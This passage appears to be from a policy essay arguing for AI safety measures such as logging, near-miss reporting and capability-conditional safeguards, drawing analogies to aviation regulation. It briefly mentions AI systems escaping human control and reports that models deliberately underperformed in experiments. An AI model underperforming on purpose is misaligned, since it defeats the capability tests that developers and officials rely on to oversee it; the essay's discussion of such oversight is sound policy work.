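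The harm from waiting is harder to show, because the worst outcomes have not happened. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. People stopped the Hugging Face attack, so it did not contradict this judgement, but the attack came only five months after its publication.

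Keeping logs, reporting near misses and restricting agents' access to the internet are worth doing on either view. These measures impose little burden if AI turns out to be fairly safe, and they produce the evidence that officials lack. Counting close encounters near an airport serves the same purpose in aviation.

Developers can make more expensive measures conditional on a model's abilities. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and in several of these the company commits to steps such as adding security or delaying release if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Staged approval of twin-engine flights worked similarly. Committing in advance avoids both acting too early and arguing afterward, but it relies on a test to show when a model has reached that level. The FAA could count engine shutdowns, whereas an AI developer has to measure an ability that the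 model may not display in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have deliberately underperformed in experiments.
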